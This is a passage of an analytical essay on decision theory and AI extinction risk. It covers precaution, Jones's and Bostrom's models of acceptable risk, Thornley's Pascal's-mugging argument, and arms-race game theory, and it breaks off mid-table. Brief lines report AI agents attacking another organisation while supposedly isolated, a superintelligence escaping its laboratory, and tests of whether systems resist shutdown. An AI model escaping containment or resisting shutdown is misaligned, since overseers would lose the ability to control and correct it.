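Every table in this section depends on a complete list of the possible states of the world, which is a lot to assume about a technology that doesn't exist yet. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, give an example from monetary policy. Two economists modelled the American central bank from 1960 onwards as if it were weighing three theories of inflation, though in 1960 nobody had yet developed two of them. The economists gave each of those two a starting probability of 1%. Dominitz and Manski think it would have been more accurate to treat them as part of a "residual state", a catch-all for whatever nobody has thought of.

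In ordinary decision theory, a state is either possible or not. Dominitz and Manski instead give each state a degree of membership, between 0 and 1, in the set of possibilities. These degrees are not probabilities and don't have to add up to 1, so a decision-maker can raise one without lowering any of the others.

They then adapt minimax regret by multiplying the shortfall in each state by the state's degree of membership. In the first table, suppose that "machines are safe" has a degree of 1 and "machines are dangerous" has a degree of 0.05. The largest weighted shortfall is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 for building and 1 × 60 = 60 for waiting, so the government builds. At a degree of 0.1, the weighted shortfall for building rises to 100, so the government waits. The decision changes at a degree of 0.06, and odds of 0.06 to 1 equal a probability of 5.7%. In a table this simple, degrees of membership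 work exactly like odds, and the new rule agrees with expected value.

Maximin works badly when outcomes are multiplied by degrees in this way. If every outcome is positive, multiplying those in an impossible state by a degree of 0 makes them the worst in the table, so that state determines the choice. Dominitz and Manski therefore drop maximin and keep the other two rules.

Their method differs most from the usual one in how it treats the residual state. Nobody can say what an act would be worth in a state that nobody has imagined, but a decision-maker may be able to put bounds on how much better one act could be than another. They illustrate this with the precautionary principle. Following the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, they suppose that one option is safe and well understood and the other is open to unpleasant surprises. In the table, suppose that "dangerous" again has a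 degree of 0.05, so that the government would build if the list were complete. Now add a residual state with a degree of 0.02, in which waiting is better than building by anything from 0 to 5,000. Building could then have a weighted shortfall of 0.02 × 5,000 = 100, which is more than the 60 for waiting, so the government should wait.

This is a precise argument for caution about the unknown, but it works only because we assumed that surprises would never favour building. If building could also turn out to be better by up to 5,000, waiting would have the same weighted shortfall of 100, and the rule wouldn't favour either act. This is another form of Sunstein's objection. Supporters of a pause need a reason to think that building carries most of the unknown dangers. They have a fairly good one, since humanity has lived without superintelligence for its whole history. But a world in which several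 countries race to build it, or try to enforce a ban on it, would also be new.

Dominitz and Manski don't apply their method to AI in this paper, and they leave open whether people will find degrees of membership useful in practice. Someone who can't give a probability for a surprise may find it just as hard to choose between degrees of 0.02 and 0.01, and in this example that choice decides whether the government builds.

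### Precaution in the debate about AI

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement that applies the prohibitory form of the principle to superintelligence. It called for a ban on development until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that people can do it safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent figures signed it. Like Wingspread, the statement puts the burden of proof on those who want to build. But it is less vulnerable to Sunstein's objection than a rule against all possible risks, because it covers only one technology and sets conditions for lifting the ban. Its supporters still have to show that the dangers of waiting are smaller than the dangers of building.

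Yudkowsky and Soares don't need the precautionary principle to argue for their ban, because expected value alone supports it at the probabilities they believe in. The principle matters more to people who have no idea whether the probability is 1% or 20%.

Opponents of limits on AI have mostly pointed to the losses caution would cause. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future and warned that too much regulation could kill a promising industry. He counted falling behind among the dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor object instead to where the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof.

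Some AI researchers want to adopt a more practical way of placing the burden of proof on developers, one that engineers in other dangerous industries already use. Before anyone operates a system, its makers write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its purpose. Barrett and colleagues think safety cases may no longer be enough, because companies are under pressure to release systems quickly, and AI can now write a coherent safety case that no human properly understands. They would apply their own method to decisions not to deploy a system as well as decisions to deploy one, so caution would not be the default choice.

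Philosophers have also invoked precaution for the sake of AI systems, which might be able to suffer. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, describes a version in which people must take proportionate, fairly undemanding measures to protect any system whose chance of being sentient is high enough. Jonathan Birch, one of its defenders, doesn't give a figure for that chance, but says it must be one that it would be "irresponsible to ignore". McClelland replies that estimates of AI sentience are so uncertain that nobody can tell whether a system meets the threshold.

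Thomas Metzinger has proposed avoiding the problem with a moratorium on developing AI that might be conscious. McClelland thinks this fails for a similar reason, because people disagree even about whether there is serious uncertainty. Some are confident that present language models aren't conscious, but others aren't confident of that. A threshold for extinction risk would face the same difficulty, since some people are confident that AI can't kill everyone and others think it probably will.

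Precautions that protect AI systems could also conflict with precautions that protect humans. To test whether a system is dangerous, researchers deceive it, put it under pressure and see whether it resists being switched off. Someone who thought the system might suffer could have good reason to object to these tests.

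## When could a large risk be worth taking?

If a safe superintelligence is worth 100 and a dangerous one −1,000, as in the tables above, someone who must choose between building now and never building should accept at most a 9% chance of danger. Those values were only an illustration, and a larger benefit could justify a larger risk. Two people who take extinction seriously have calculated how large. Charles Jones, whose model of safety spending assumed that people would develop AI, asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) whether they should. Nick Bostrom, who in 2013 placed enormous value on even a minute reduction in extinction risk, argued in 2026 that people alive today may have good reason to accept a high risk of extinction.

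### Growth against extinction

Jones imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year, about five times the normal American rate, but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People can run it for as long as they like, then switch it off and keep what they have gained. Another year is worthwhile if

yearly risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth,

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of a year's consumption. For an average American it is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a year's consumption is about $40,000. The first year of running the AI therefore costs 1% × 6 = 6% and gains 10%. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and another dollar means less to them, so the value of a year of life rises. They should stop when it reaches 10, because the risk then costs as much as the growth is worth.

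How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. Under one common assumption, log utility, every doubling of consumption makes people better off by the same amount, however rich they already are. The value of a year of life then rises slowly, by 1 each time consumption grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. To get from 6 to 10, people have to become e⁴, or about 55, times richer. That takes 40 years, and their chance of surviving so long is e^(−0.01 × 40), or 67%. Someone with log utility should therefore accept a 33% chance of human extinction for a 67% chance of being 55 times richer. (Income per person in the United States has grown about 18-fold since 1870.)

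Many economists assume that the benefit of extra consumption shrinks faster than log utility implies. They measure how fast it shrinks with a number, γ, which is 1 for log utility. If γ is above 1, there is a limit to how well off consumption can make anyone. With γ = 2, a year of an average American's life is worth 6 today in Jones's units and would be worth 7 with infinite consumption. In that case, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. With γ = 3, the limit is 6.5 and they should stop at a risk of about 2%.

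The 33% also depends on the yearly risk, which Jones says he made up. If that risk were 2% instead of 1%, the first year would bring a 12% loss and a 10% gain, so nobody should switch the AI on, even with log utility.

Jones's second model has a single risk when people adopt AI, instead of a yearly one. He asks how large that risk can be before they should refuse. He assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the largest one-time risk worth taking.

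| What AI brings | γ = 1.01 (almost log utility) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk, because it would raise utility by just a sixth, from 6 to a ceiling of 7. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to that ceiling anyway.

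Longer lives make much more difference, because another year of life is worth having even if it is no richer than the last. Jones discounts future well-being by 1% a year, and a 1% chance of dying each year reduces its value in the same way. A steady life worth 1 a year is therefore worth 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 in total. If AI halves the death rate, the total rises to 1 ÷ 0.015 = 66.7. A risk x is then worth taking if

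(1 − x) × 66.7 > 50,

which is true whenever x is below 25%. Faster growth adds only a few percentage points to that. So unless people's appetite for wealth is almost unlimited, the case for accepting a large risk depends on AI making them live much longer.

### Where the 97% comes from

Bostrom assumes a much greater gain in lifespan. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he assumes the average person alive today has 40 years left, roughly the gap between life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). A superintelligence might help doctors keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries, about 0.07% of healthy people in their early twenties die each year, and someone who always faced that risk would live about 1,400 more years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

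Suppose that launching a superintelligence now would kill everyone immediately with probability x, and that the alternative is never to launch one. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

Dividing by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so x must be below about 97%. Even a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that people already expect.

Bostrom's general formula also allows for a change in the quality of life:

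x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀).

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. With m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and no change in quality, the threshold is again 97%. If people gained only 20 years, giving them 60 left instead of 40, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or one third. If those 60 years were also twice as good, the threshold would be two thirds.

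Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will soon die without the operation. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which some writers use. About 170,000 people die every day. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody does.

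### How long to wait

A patient may also be able to wait for a better surgeon. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk every year, but people go on dying in the meantime. To maximise average life expectancy, they should launch once the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r),

where r measures the speed of safety research. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is 0.105 (the yearly 10% converted to a continuous rate), and

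p* = (0.025 − 0.0007) ÷ (0.025 + 0.105) ≈ 19%.

At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during the year, and they would have had an 81% chance of surviving a launch, so waiting would also reduce the average person's chance of survival by about 2 percentage points.

The table uses Bostrom's formula to show how long people should wait from different starting points.

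| Risk if launched today | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | no wait | no wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | no wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | no wait | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2 years |
| Risk remaining after any wait | 69% | 19% | 3.4% | 1% |

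If research is fast, the risk soon becomes small and people don't have to wait long. If it is very slow, they gain little by waiting. The longest delays come when research speed is between these extremes and the starting risk is high. Bostrom emphasises that most of the delays are modest, but it matters as much that, in the last row, people who start with a 95% risk and reduce it by 10% a year should wait 15 years and then accept a 19% chance that everyone dies.

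Bostrom then changes the assumptions about what people value. The next table shows the cumulative effect of these changes on one case, in which the risk starts at 50% and research removes 10% of it a year.

| Assumption | Wait | Risk at launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every year of life counts equally | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Future years count for 3% less with each year of delay | 11.3 years | 15% |
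| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Additional years add less and less value | about 8 years | 21% |

Discounting the future makes people more willing to delay a launch, because most of the benefit is centuries away. It also greatly lowers the original threshold for the largest acceptable risk. At a discount rate of 3%, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years now and one of 40 years is worth about 18, so the threshold falls from 97% to 44%. However, if life after a launch would be far better, discounting can become a reason to launch sooner.

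The last row accounts for risk aversion. Few people would toss a coin to decide whether to double their remaining years or die immediately, even though the average outcome is the same as not playing. Bostrom models this with concave utility, meaning that each additional year is worth less than the one before. He takes the rate of decline from studies of how people value years of life, but those studies concerned ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether the same rate applies to a life of 1,400 years.

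His model also makes short waits look more costly than they are. He gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which produces the right average lifespan but implies 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people. At 170,000 a day, the actual number is about 62 million, or 0.8% of the population, since most people are decades away from the ages at which death becomes likely. If we put 0.8% into the formula and keep research at 10% a year, people should wait until the risk is about 6%, not 19%. (The threshold would rise somewhat as the people now alive grew older.)

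### Move fast, then pause

Safety research will probably go faster once researchers can study the dangerous system itself. Bostrom therefore models very rapid progress in the weeks or months after a superintelligence is ready, then about a year of fairly fast progress, then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. In many of the cases he tries, the best pause before deployment lasts between a few months and a few years. In some of them, people should also build the system sooner, because an hour of safety research achieves more once it exists.

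If developers can test the system, they should let the launch date depend on the results, launching early if it keeps passing and holding back if it keeps failing. The tests in Bostrom's model can usually identify a system that is almost certain to be fatal, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

The plan also depends on the system doing no harm during the pause, because in the model all of the danger comes at launch. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while they were supposed to be isolated. A superintelligence that could kill everyone after deployment might be able to escape the laboratory before deployment. If it could, rushing to build one in order to study it would be a mistake.

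Someone must also be able to stop development at the last moment. Bostrom thinks the safest way is for the leading developer to pause voluntarily and use up its lead over the others, but he notes that any such lead is now only a few months. Government bans could last longer, but they could also push the work into secret military programmes or become permanent. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

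### What success would have to bring

All these thresholds depend on how much longer people would live. If a superintelligence added five years to the average person's remaining 40, the largest risk worth taking for the sake of lifespan alone would be 1 − 40/45, or 11%. Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative because a superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections that kill young people. But he assumes that the death rate drops as soon as the launch succeeds. New treatments normally need years of clinical trials and then have to reach billions of patients, as he points out when he discusses weaker AI systems.

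Another route to the same medicine would make the gamble less attractive. Suppose that ordinary research has a 30% chance of giving people 1,400 years without a superintelligence. Their life expectancy without one is then

0.30 × 1,400 + 0.70 × 40 = 448 years,

and the threshold falls from 97% to 68%. Progress against ageing would also make it cheaper to wait. Bostrom gives the example of a 90% fall in the rate of age-related decline within five years. People could then put off launching for 50 years at about the same risk of death as a delay of less than ten years now.

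Some readers complained that Bostrom's paper models the speed of safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely medical progress is without superintelligence. The complaint is justified, since specialised AI might discover treatments. Others asked why he ignored cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Bostrom accepted that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer before deploying superintelligence, but he doubted that many people would agree to be frozen.

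Jones puts a ceiling on the value of wealth, but neither he nor Bostrom puts one on the value of a long life. Someone who thought no life could be worth more than twice an ordinary one would accept a risk of at most 50%. Bostrom considers the related idea that people who reach about 70 have had a full life and gain little from living longer. He agrees that this idea would make the best delays significantly longer. But he rejects it because illness, loneliness and pain may be the only reasons people tire of life at that age, and the new medicine could relieve them.

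Several readers also objected that death isn't the worst possible outcome. Whoever controlled a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's formula gives every year of survival a positive value, so it leaves out such outcomes. If a life of servitude were as bad as 1,400 healthy years are good, a 1% chance of it would cancel a 1% chance of success.

Life expectancy, like the value of a statistical life, does not measure who is in control, so a future in which humans live comfortably but have lost control could count as a success. Bostrom says that the highest tolerable chance of misaligned superintelligence might be 100%, because such a system might not kill everyone.

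### If future people count

Bostrom bases his calculations on a person-affecting view, under which it harms nobody if future people never exist. This view can give equal weight to everyone alive, so it isn't the same as selfishness. On an impersonal view, the loss of people who would otherwise have existed also counts. Bostrom had planned to analyse the timing from this impersonal view too, but he says in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he has left this for future work, which "might never get done".

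If humanity could last for a billion years, delaying by a year gives up only about a billionth of its future, so waiting is worthwhile as long as another year lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in a billion. If the risk starts at 50% and research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, people should wait for about 170 years, compared with nine years on the person-affecting view.

Other dangers shorten the delay. Suppose humanity has a 0.1% chance each year of dying out for some other reason, and a successful superintelligence would remove that danger. People should then launch once the risk from AI falls below about 0.9%, which takes 38 years in the same example. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) also compares the danger of launching with the dangers of waiting. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.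 Selfish developers who care about their own survival should be willing to take larger risks. Binder therefore worries that sharing safety techniques could sometimes increase the chance of extinction, presumably because a developer who would otherwise wait might then launch.

Jones also tries a lower discount rate, which gives future generations more weight. With infinite consumption and no change in mortality, the largest acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if γ is 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% if γ is 3. But if AI also halves the death rate, the largest acceptable risk rises to 91% in both cases, because every later generation would live longer too. Concern for future people therefore seems to favor taking a large risk in this case, where Jones compares adopting AI immediately with never adopting it. But if people can adopt it later at a lower risk, almost all of those future generations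 will still get the longer lives, so caring about them is a reason to wait. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while the risk can still be lowered. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* and found in corrected results that a pause is the best choice in some cases.

Many people care about later generations but give them less weight than the impersonal view does. To test how much a mild concern would matter, one reader of Bostrom's paper supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes after them. In the example where the risk starts at 50%, they would launch after about 20 years instead of nine, which would lower the risk from 19% to 6% and their own life expectancy from about 910 years to about 820.

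The same reader attacked the paper's whole approach with two bargains. In the first, a launch has a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years. In the second, a launch is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the survivors 1,400 years. Average life expectancy is the same, so the model treats the bargains as equally good. Most people would find it monstrous to kill 97% of humanity for the benefit of the rest. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future people should prefer the second bargain to the first, because the survivors could have descendants. Jones admits that his own model likewise treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, though many people feel that extinction is worse.

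Bostrom replied that the 97% is the level of risk up to which launching a superintelligence raises life expectancy under his assumptions, and that he did not mean it as a judgment of what risk is acceptable. He pointed out that his later models include some of what the simple one omits. He also suggested that deliberately killing people by lottery could be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, and that such a lottery would leave people with very unequal lives.

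Critics misrepresent the paper when they present the 97% figure as its recommendation. But one reader replied that the later models still favor accepting a large risk, though a lower one. If safety research reduces a 50% risk by 5% a year, the best launch date in the timing model comes when there is still a 32% chance that everyone dies.

### Who takes the risk, and who gains

Surgeons normally need their patients' consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree may be too much to ask, because it would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds a superintelligence.

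Häggström also thinks Bostrom substitutes years of healthy life for what people actually want. He suspects most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. His guess fits another reader's observation that societies give almost no priority to extending life far beyond its present length.

Bostrom's best evidence that people want more life comes from hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence against the view that old people have had enough of life, but it is weaker support for a gamble, because people who won't give up more than a month may not want to risk all the time they have left.

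People also care about one another. Bostrom allows for this but expects the effects to roughly cancel out, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. Häggström replies that he also cares about people who haven't been born yet, and this calculation leaves them out.

An average can also hide a conflict between people alive today. If research removes 10% of the risk a year, someone with a 10% chance of dying each year should want a launch once the risk falls to about 48%. A healthy 20-year-old gains no years from an early launch, because the death rate Bostrom expects afterwards is the same as a healthy 20-year-old's today. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer earlier dates than the comfortable and secure. He sees this as an argument for speed, at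 least for those who think policy should give extra weight to whoever is worst off.

That argument assumes that the worst-off would get the treatment. Suppose that only a tenth of people gained 1,400 years and the rest still had 40. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be

0.10 × 1,400 + 0.90 × 40 = 176 years,

so a launch would raise the average at any risk below 77%. But nine people in ten would run that risk and gain no years at all. If the poor were among them, giving their interests extra weight would be a reason to wait.

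Häggström most fears that powerful people will treat the paper as a guide to policy. He worried in particular that it would encourage Dario Amodei to press ahead with AI, though Amodei has since called for slower development.

Building a superintelligence is more like risky surgery than Russian roulette in one respect, because people who refuse to play roulette are safe, whereas people who never build a superintelligence still grow old and die. But surgery endangers only the patient, and the surgeon has usually performed the operation before. Launching a superintelligence would endanger everyone at once, including healthy children and people who had refused, and nobody would have done it before. Some people would die during a pause that they may not have agreed to either, but a pause leaves them with the risks they already faced, while a launch exposes everyone to a new one.

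## If replacement is likely but not certain, what can still be changed?

A mathematician, an AI company and a government each control only a small part of what happens, but Jones and Bostrom ask what humanity should do, as if somebody could decide for everyone. To choose well, each actor needs to know how much difference an act would make, which they can't work out from a p(doom) of 60%.

### The stranger and the coin

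Elliott Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time, sending everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for the listener's wallet. The listener thinks the stranger almost certainly can't do this, and objects that the offer sounds like a Pascal's mugging, in which a vast prize is supposed to make up for a tiny chance of winning it. The stranger replies that it can't be one, because the chance of hell is 50%.

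Suppose a stranger says you should give him your wallet because you are likely to go to hell. However likely hell is, you have no reason to pay him, because paying would almost certainly make no difference. People who defend work on AI safety by pointing to a high p(doom) make the same mistake as the stranger, unless they also show that the work has a reasonable chance of preventing doom.

Thornley thinks it does, because the situation is still fluid and his readers are at most about four steps away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. Being close to powerful people isn't the same as influencing them, but even a pessimistic estimate gives a far larger chance than the stranger's. Suppose that a message has to pass through four people, that each has a 10% chance of acting on it, and that it would then lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The expected reduction is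 0.1⁴ × 0.01, or one in a million, which is worth 8,000 of the eight billion people now alive. (All of these numbers are guesses, and bad advice could raise the risk instead.)

One reader of Thornley's article replied that people who mention a high p(doom) are usually arguing about what society or the American government should do. Thornley accepted that a government can probably do something about a large risk, so that premise can go unstated. But he thinks the premise that one person can do something about it is much too doubtful to leave unstated when that person is wondering whether to change careers.

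### Small shares of a large effort

Another reader pointed out that many tiny contributions can add up. If 10,000 people each lowered the risk by one in a million, together they would lower it by one percentage point, saving 80 million lives on average. If each of them ignored their own contribution because it was so small, none of those lives would be saved.

Voting works in a similar way. Suppose the better of two candidates would bring each of 100 million citizens a benefit worth $100, and one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election. The total benefit is $10 billion, so the vote is worth $1,000 to the country on average. Few people would say that someone who votes for that reason has fallen for Pascal's mugging. Few would say it of the pilots in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* either, though each precaution they take lowers the chance of a crash only very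 slightly.

But voters know that votes will decide the election and which candidate their own vote will help. Nobody knows whether any amount of safety research would be enough, and some of it may speed up the development of dangerous systems. The comparison with voting therefore works only if the whole effort has a fair chance of success. It would fail if 10,000 people together had a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction.

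Gowers's figure of more than eight million expected lives is also for a joint effort. If 1,000 mathematicians did the work, each would save an average of more than 8,000 expected lives, though the first few would probably save more than the last few. The figure is right only if his 0.1% cut in risk means a tenth of a percentage point. If it means 0.1% of a 10% risk, the work would save only a tenth as many lives.

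Jacob Tsimerman, who founded the institute that Gowers advises, announced that he was giving up mathematical research just after receiving a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. According to Gowers, Tsimerman readily admits that an international treaty to slow AI would probably do far more for safety than better theory, especially in the short term. The theory can still be worth working on, because a mathematician can't bring about a treaty by himself and has to compare the theory with the other things he could do.

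### Testing fatalism

Fatalists think that if catastrophe is very likely, trying to prevent it is pointless. One way to test this is to assume that a given effort always shifts the odds by the same proportion. If the probability of catastrophe is 90%, the odds are 9 to 1. Lowering the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) by 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 0.905, which reduces them to about 8.14 to 1.

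| Probability before | Probability after | Reduction in percentage points | Lives saved on average, out of 8 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.91% | 0.09 | 8 million |
| 10% | 9.1% | 0.9 | 69 million |
| 50% | 47.5% | 2.5 | 200 million |
| 90% | 89.1% | 0.9 | 75 million |
| 99% | 98.9% | 0.1 | 8 million |

On this assumption, effort achieves the most when the chance of replacement is 50%. It achieves much less at 99%, and equally little at 1%. A fatalist who puts the risk at 99% therefore has as much reason to act as an optimist who puts it at 1%, and both have less reason than someone who has no idea which outcome will happen.

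The constant shift is a modelling assumption, and nobody has measured it. Effort has no effect if the outcome is already settled, if no company will use the results, or if somebody else would have done the same work anyway. It can also have a much larger effect if the other conditions for survival are likely to be met. Suppose that humanity survives only if researchers find a safe design and governments then make everyone use it, and that each step has a 10% chance of success, so the chance of survival is 1%. Research that doubled the chance of finding a safe design would raise the chance of survival to 2%. But if governments were already 90% likely to make everyone use a safe design, the same research would raise the chance of survival from 9% to 18%.

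A high probability can also combine two very different situations. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that catastrophe is already unavoidable and a 20% chance that its probability is only 50%. Their overall probability of catastrophe is 0.80 × 100% + 0.20 × 50% = 90%. The effort in the table would now lower that by 0.20 × 2.5 = 0.5 percentage points instead of 0.9, because it helps only if catastrophe is still avoidable. They should choose the work that would help most in that case, while recognizing that it is the less likely one.

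*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* is a reply to Yudkowsky, who thinks that humanity is very likely doomed but that people should still try to raise the log-odds of survival, which he calls "dying with dignity". The reply objects that the phrase is depressing and would make its own author work less well. It recommends playing to your outs instead, as a losing card player should play as if a card that could still win the game might come. Which attitude works better probably depends on the person. However, equal gains in log-odds don't do equal good. A gain of 0.1 saves about 24 times as many lives in expectation when the chance of doom is 50% as when it is 99%.

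Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks the risk from AI depends on how carefully companies train their systems, how well they can see inside them, and whether they hold a system back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Amodei runs one of those companies, so he has more influence over the risk than nearly all his readers. But any forecast of 60% already includes a guess about how hard people will try to prevent disaster. If safety researchers read it and gave up, the true risk would be higher than 60%.

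### A person's own plans

People who can't change the outcome still have to decide how much to save. Suppose that someone works for one period of life and is retired for another of equal length, unless full replacement comes first. If every doubling of spending is worth the same to them and savings earn no interest, the best share of their earnings to save is

s ÷ (1 + s),

where s is the chance that they will be alive to spend the money. Someone certain of a retirement should save half. At a 5% chance of replacement they should save 49%, at 60% they should save 29%, and at 90% they should save 9%. Even a person who expects not to live that long should therefore save a good deal, because an old age without money would be so bad. The formula also leaves out a future in which machines take people's jobs but don't kill them. Savings would matter more in that case, since there would be no wages.

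The probability of replacement matters most for career choices whose rewards are far away. Ten years of training for a forty-year career loses much of its value if there is a 60% chance that nobody will be around in twenty years, while a skill that someone can use next year loses very little. The choice also depends on how much a person gives up by changing course. Tsimerman's second reason for leaving mathematics was that he saw little future for the kind of research he enjoyed. He was therefore giving up less than he would have a decade earlier, so even a small chance of reducing the risk could justify the move. The difference someone makes by joining or leaving an AI company also depends on how they compare with whoever would otherwise do the job.

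The probability gives less guidance on whether to have children. If there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction within twenty years, a child born now has a 90% chance of growing up, leaving other risks aside. At 60%, the decision depends largely on whether the parents think a short, happy life is worth having or think it is wrong to start a life that will probably end early. People who put off the decision until the danger passes may no longer be able to have children, and waiting does nothing to reduce the danger.

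A person who expects the end of the world may be tempted to borrow money they can't repay, neglect their health or ignore their obligations. These are bad bets unless the end is almost certain and very near. Someone who puts the risk at 60% still believes there is a 40% chance they will have to live with the debts. These choices may also hurt other people, and the harm is no smaller if those people have only a few years left.

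Others may be tempted to use sabotage or violence against the people they blame. This would certainly harm the victims, and its benefit is very doubtful. Companies would replace what they had lost and work in greater secrecy, and politicians would find it easier to dismiss everyone who had warned of the danger, including those working for a treaty. The victims also have rights, however high someone else thinks the risk is.

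Even someone who feels sure that a drastic act would help has a further reason for restraint. Suppose the act would really do harm, and ten people independently consider it. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it would help, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Nick Bostrom and two colleagues called this the unilateralist's curse. If other people with the same information have all decided against an act, the person who still favours it is probably mistaken.

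### Why rivals race towards a disaster they both fear

Companies and states can change the odds much more than a single person can, but they have rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) describes a race in which two states each deploy a dangerous AI system even though each expects to lose by doing so.

The state that deploys first (the leader) and the one that doesn't (the follower) can expect

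Leader: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I
Follower: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

where V is the value of a safe system, π is the chance that the system is safe, and D is what each state loses if it isn't. I is the cost of deploying the system, and S is the share of the benefits that goes to the follower. Tan expects S to be close to zero, because whoever has the first system would dominate everyone else.

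Suppose that V is 100, I is 5, S is 0 and there is a 90% chance that the system is safe.

| | Disaster costs each state 1,000 | Disaster costs each state 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deploy first | −15 | −915 |
| Let the rival deploy first | −100 | −1,000 |
| Advantage of deploying first | 85 | 85 |

Both states would prefer that nobody deployed anything, an outcome worth 0. But each would rather deploy first than let its rival do so. The possible disaster would harm the leader and the follower equally, so making it ten times worse leaves the advantage of deploying first at 85.

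Tan calls the range of V in which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". If each state loses 1,000 in a disaster, deploying is worthwhile in itself only if V is above about 117, but a state that fears being second will deploy once V is above 5.6. If each state loses 10,000, the upper limit rises to about 1,117 and the lower limit stays at 5.6. A worse disaster therefore widens the region without making states more cautious.

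Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so the more terrible a war would be, the stronger its reason not to start one. In the AI race, a country that waits is still exposed to its rival's mistakes.

A state that thinks it is more careful than its rival has an even stronger reason to deploy first. If it gives its own system a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's an 80% chance, the advantage of deploying first rises from 85 to 185. Tan calls the extra 100 a "saviour premium". This premium grows with the size of the possible disaster, so those who fear AI most may be the most eager to build it first. Tan sees this reasoning among the leaders of several AI companies, but if rivals each think they are the more careful one, at least one of them is wrong.

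All of this depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the other state waits. If the rival would wait too, waiting is worth 0 and deploying is worth −15, so a sensible state waits. Tan justifies the assumption by saying the race is already under way, but the dispute is about whether states can still stop it.

### When restraint is possible

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that choose at the same time whether to develop AI carefully or accelerate. They don't assume that the rival will race. The country that reaches artificial general intelligence first receives A and the other receives B. A careful country has a chance x, below one half, of beating a rival that accelerates. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger.

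Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%. Each country's expected payoffs are then

| | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
| --- | --- | --- |
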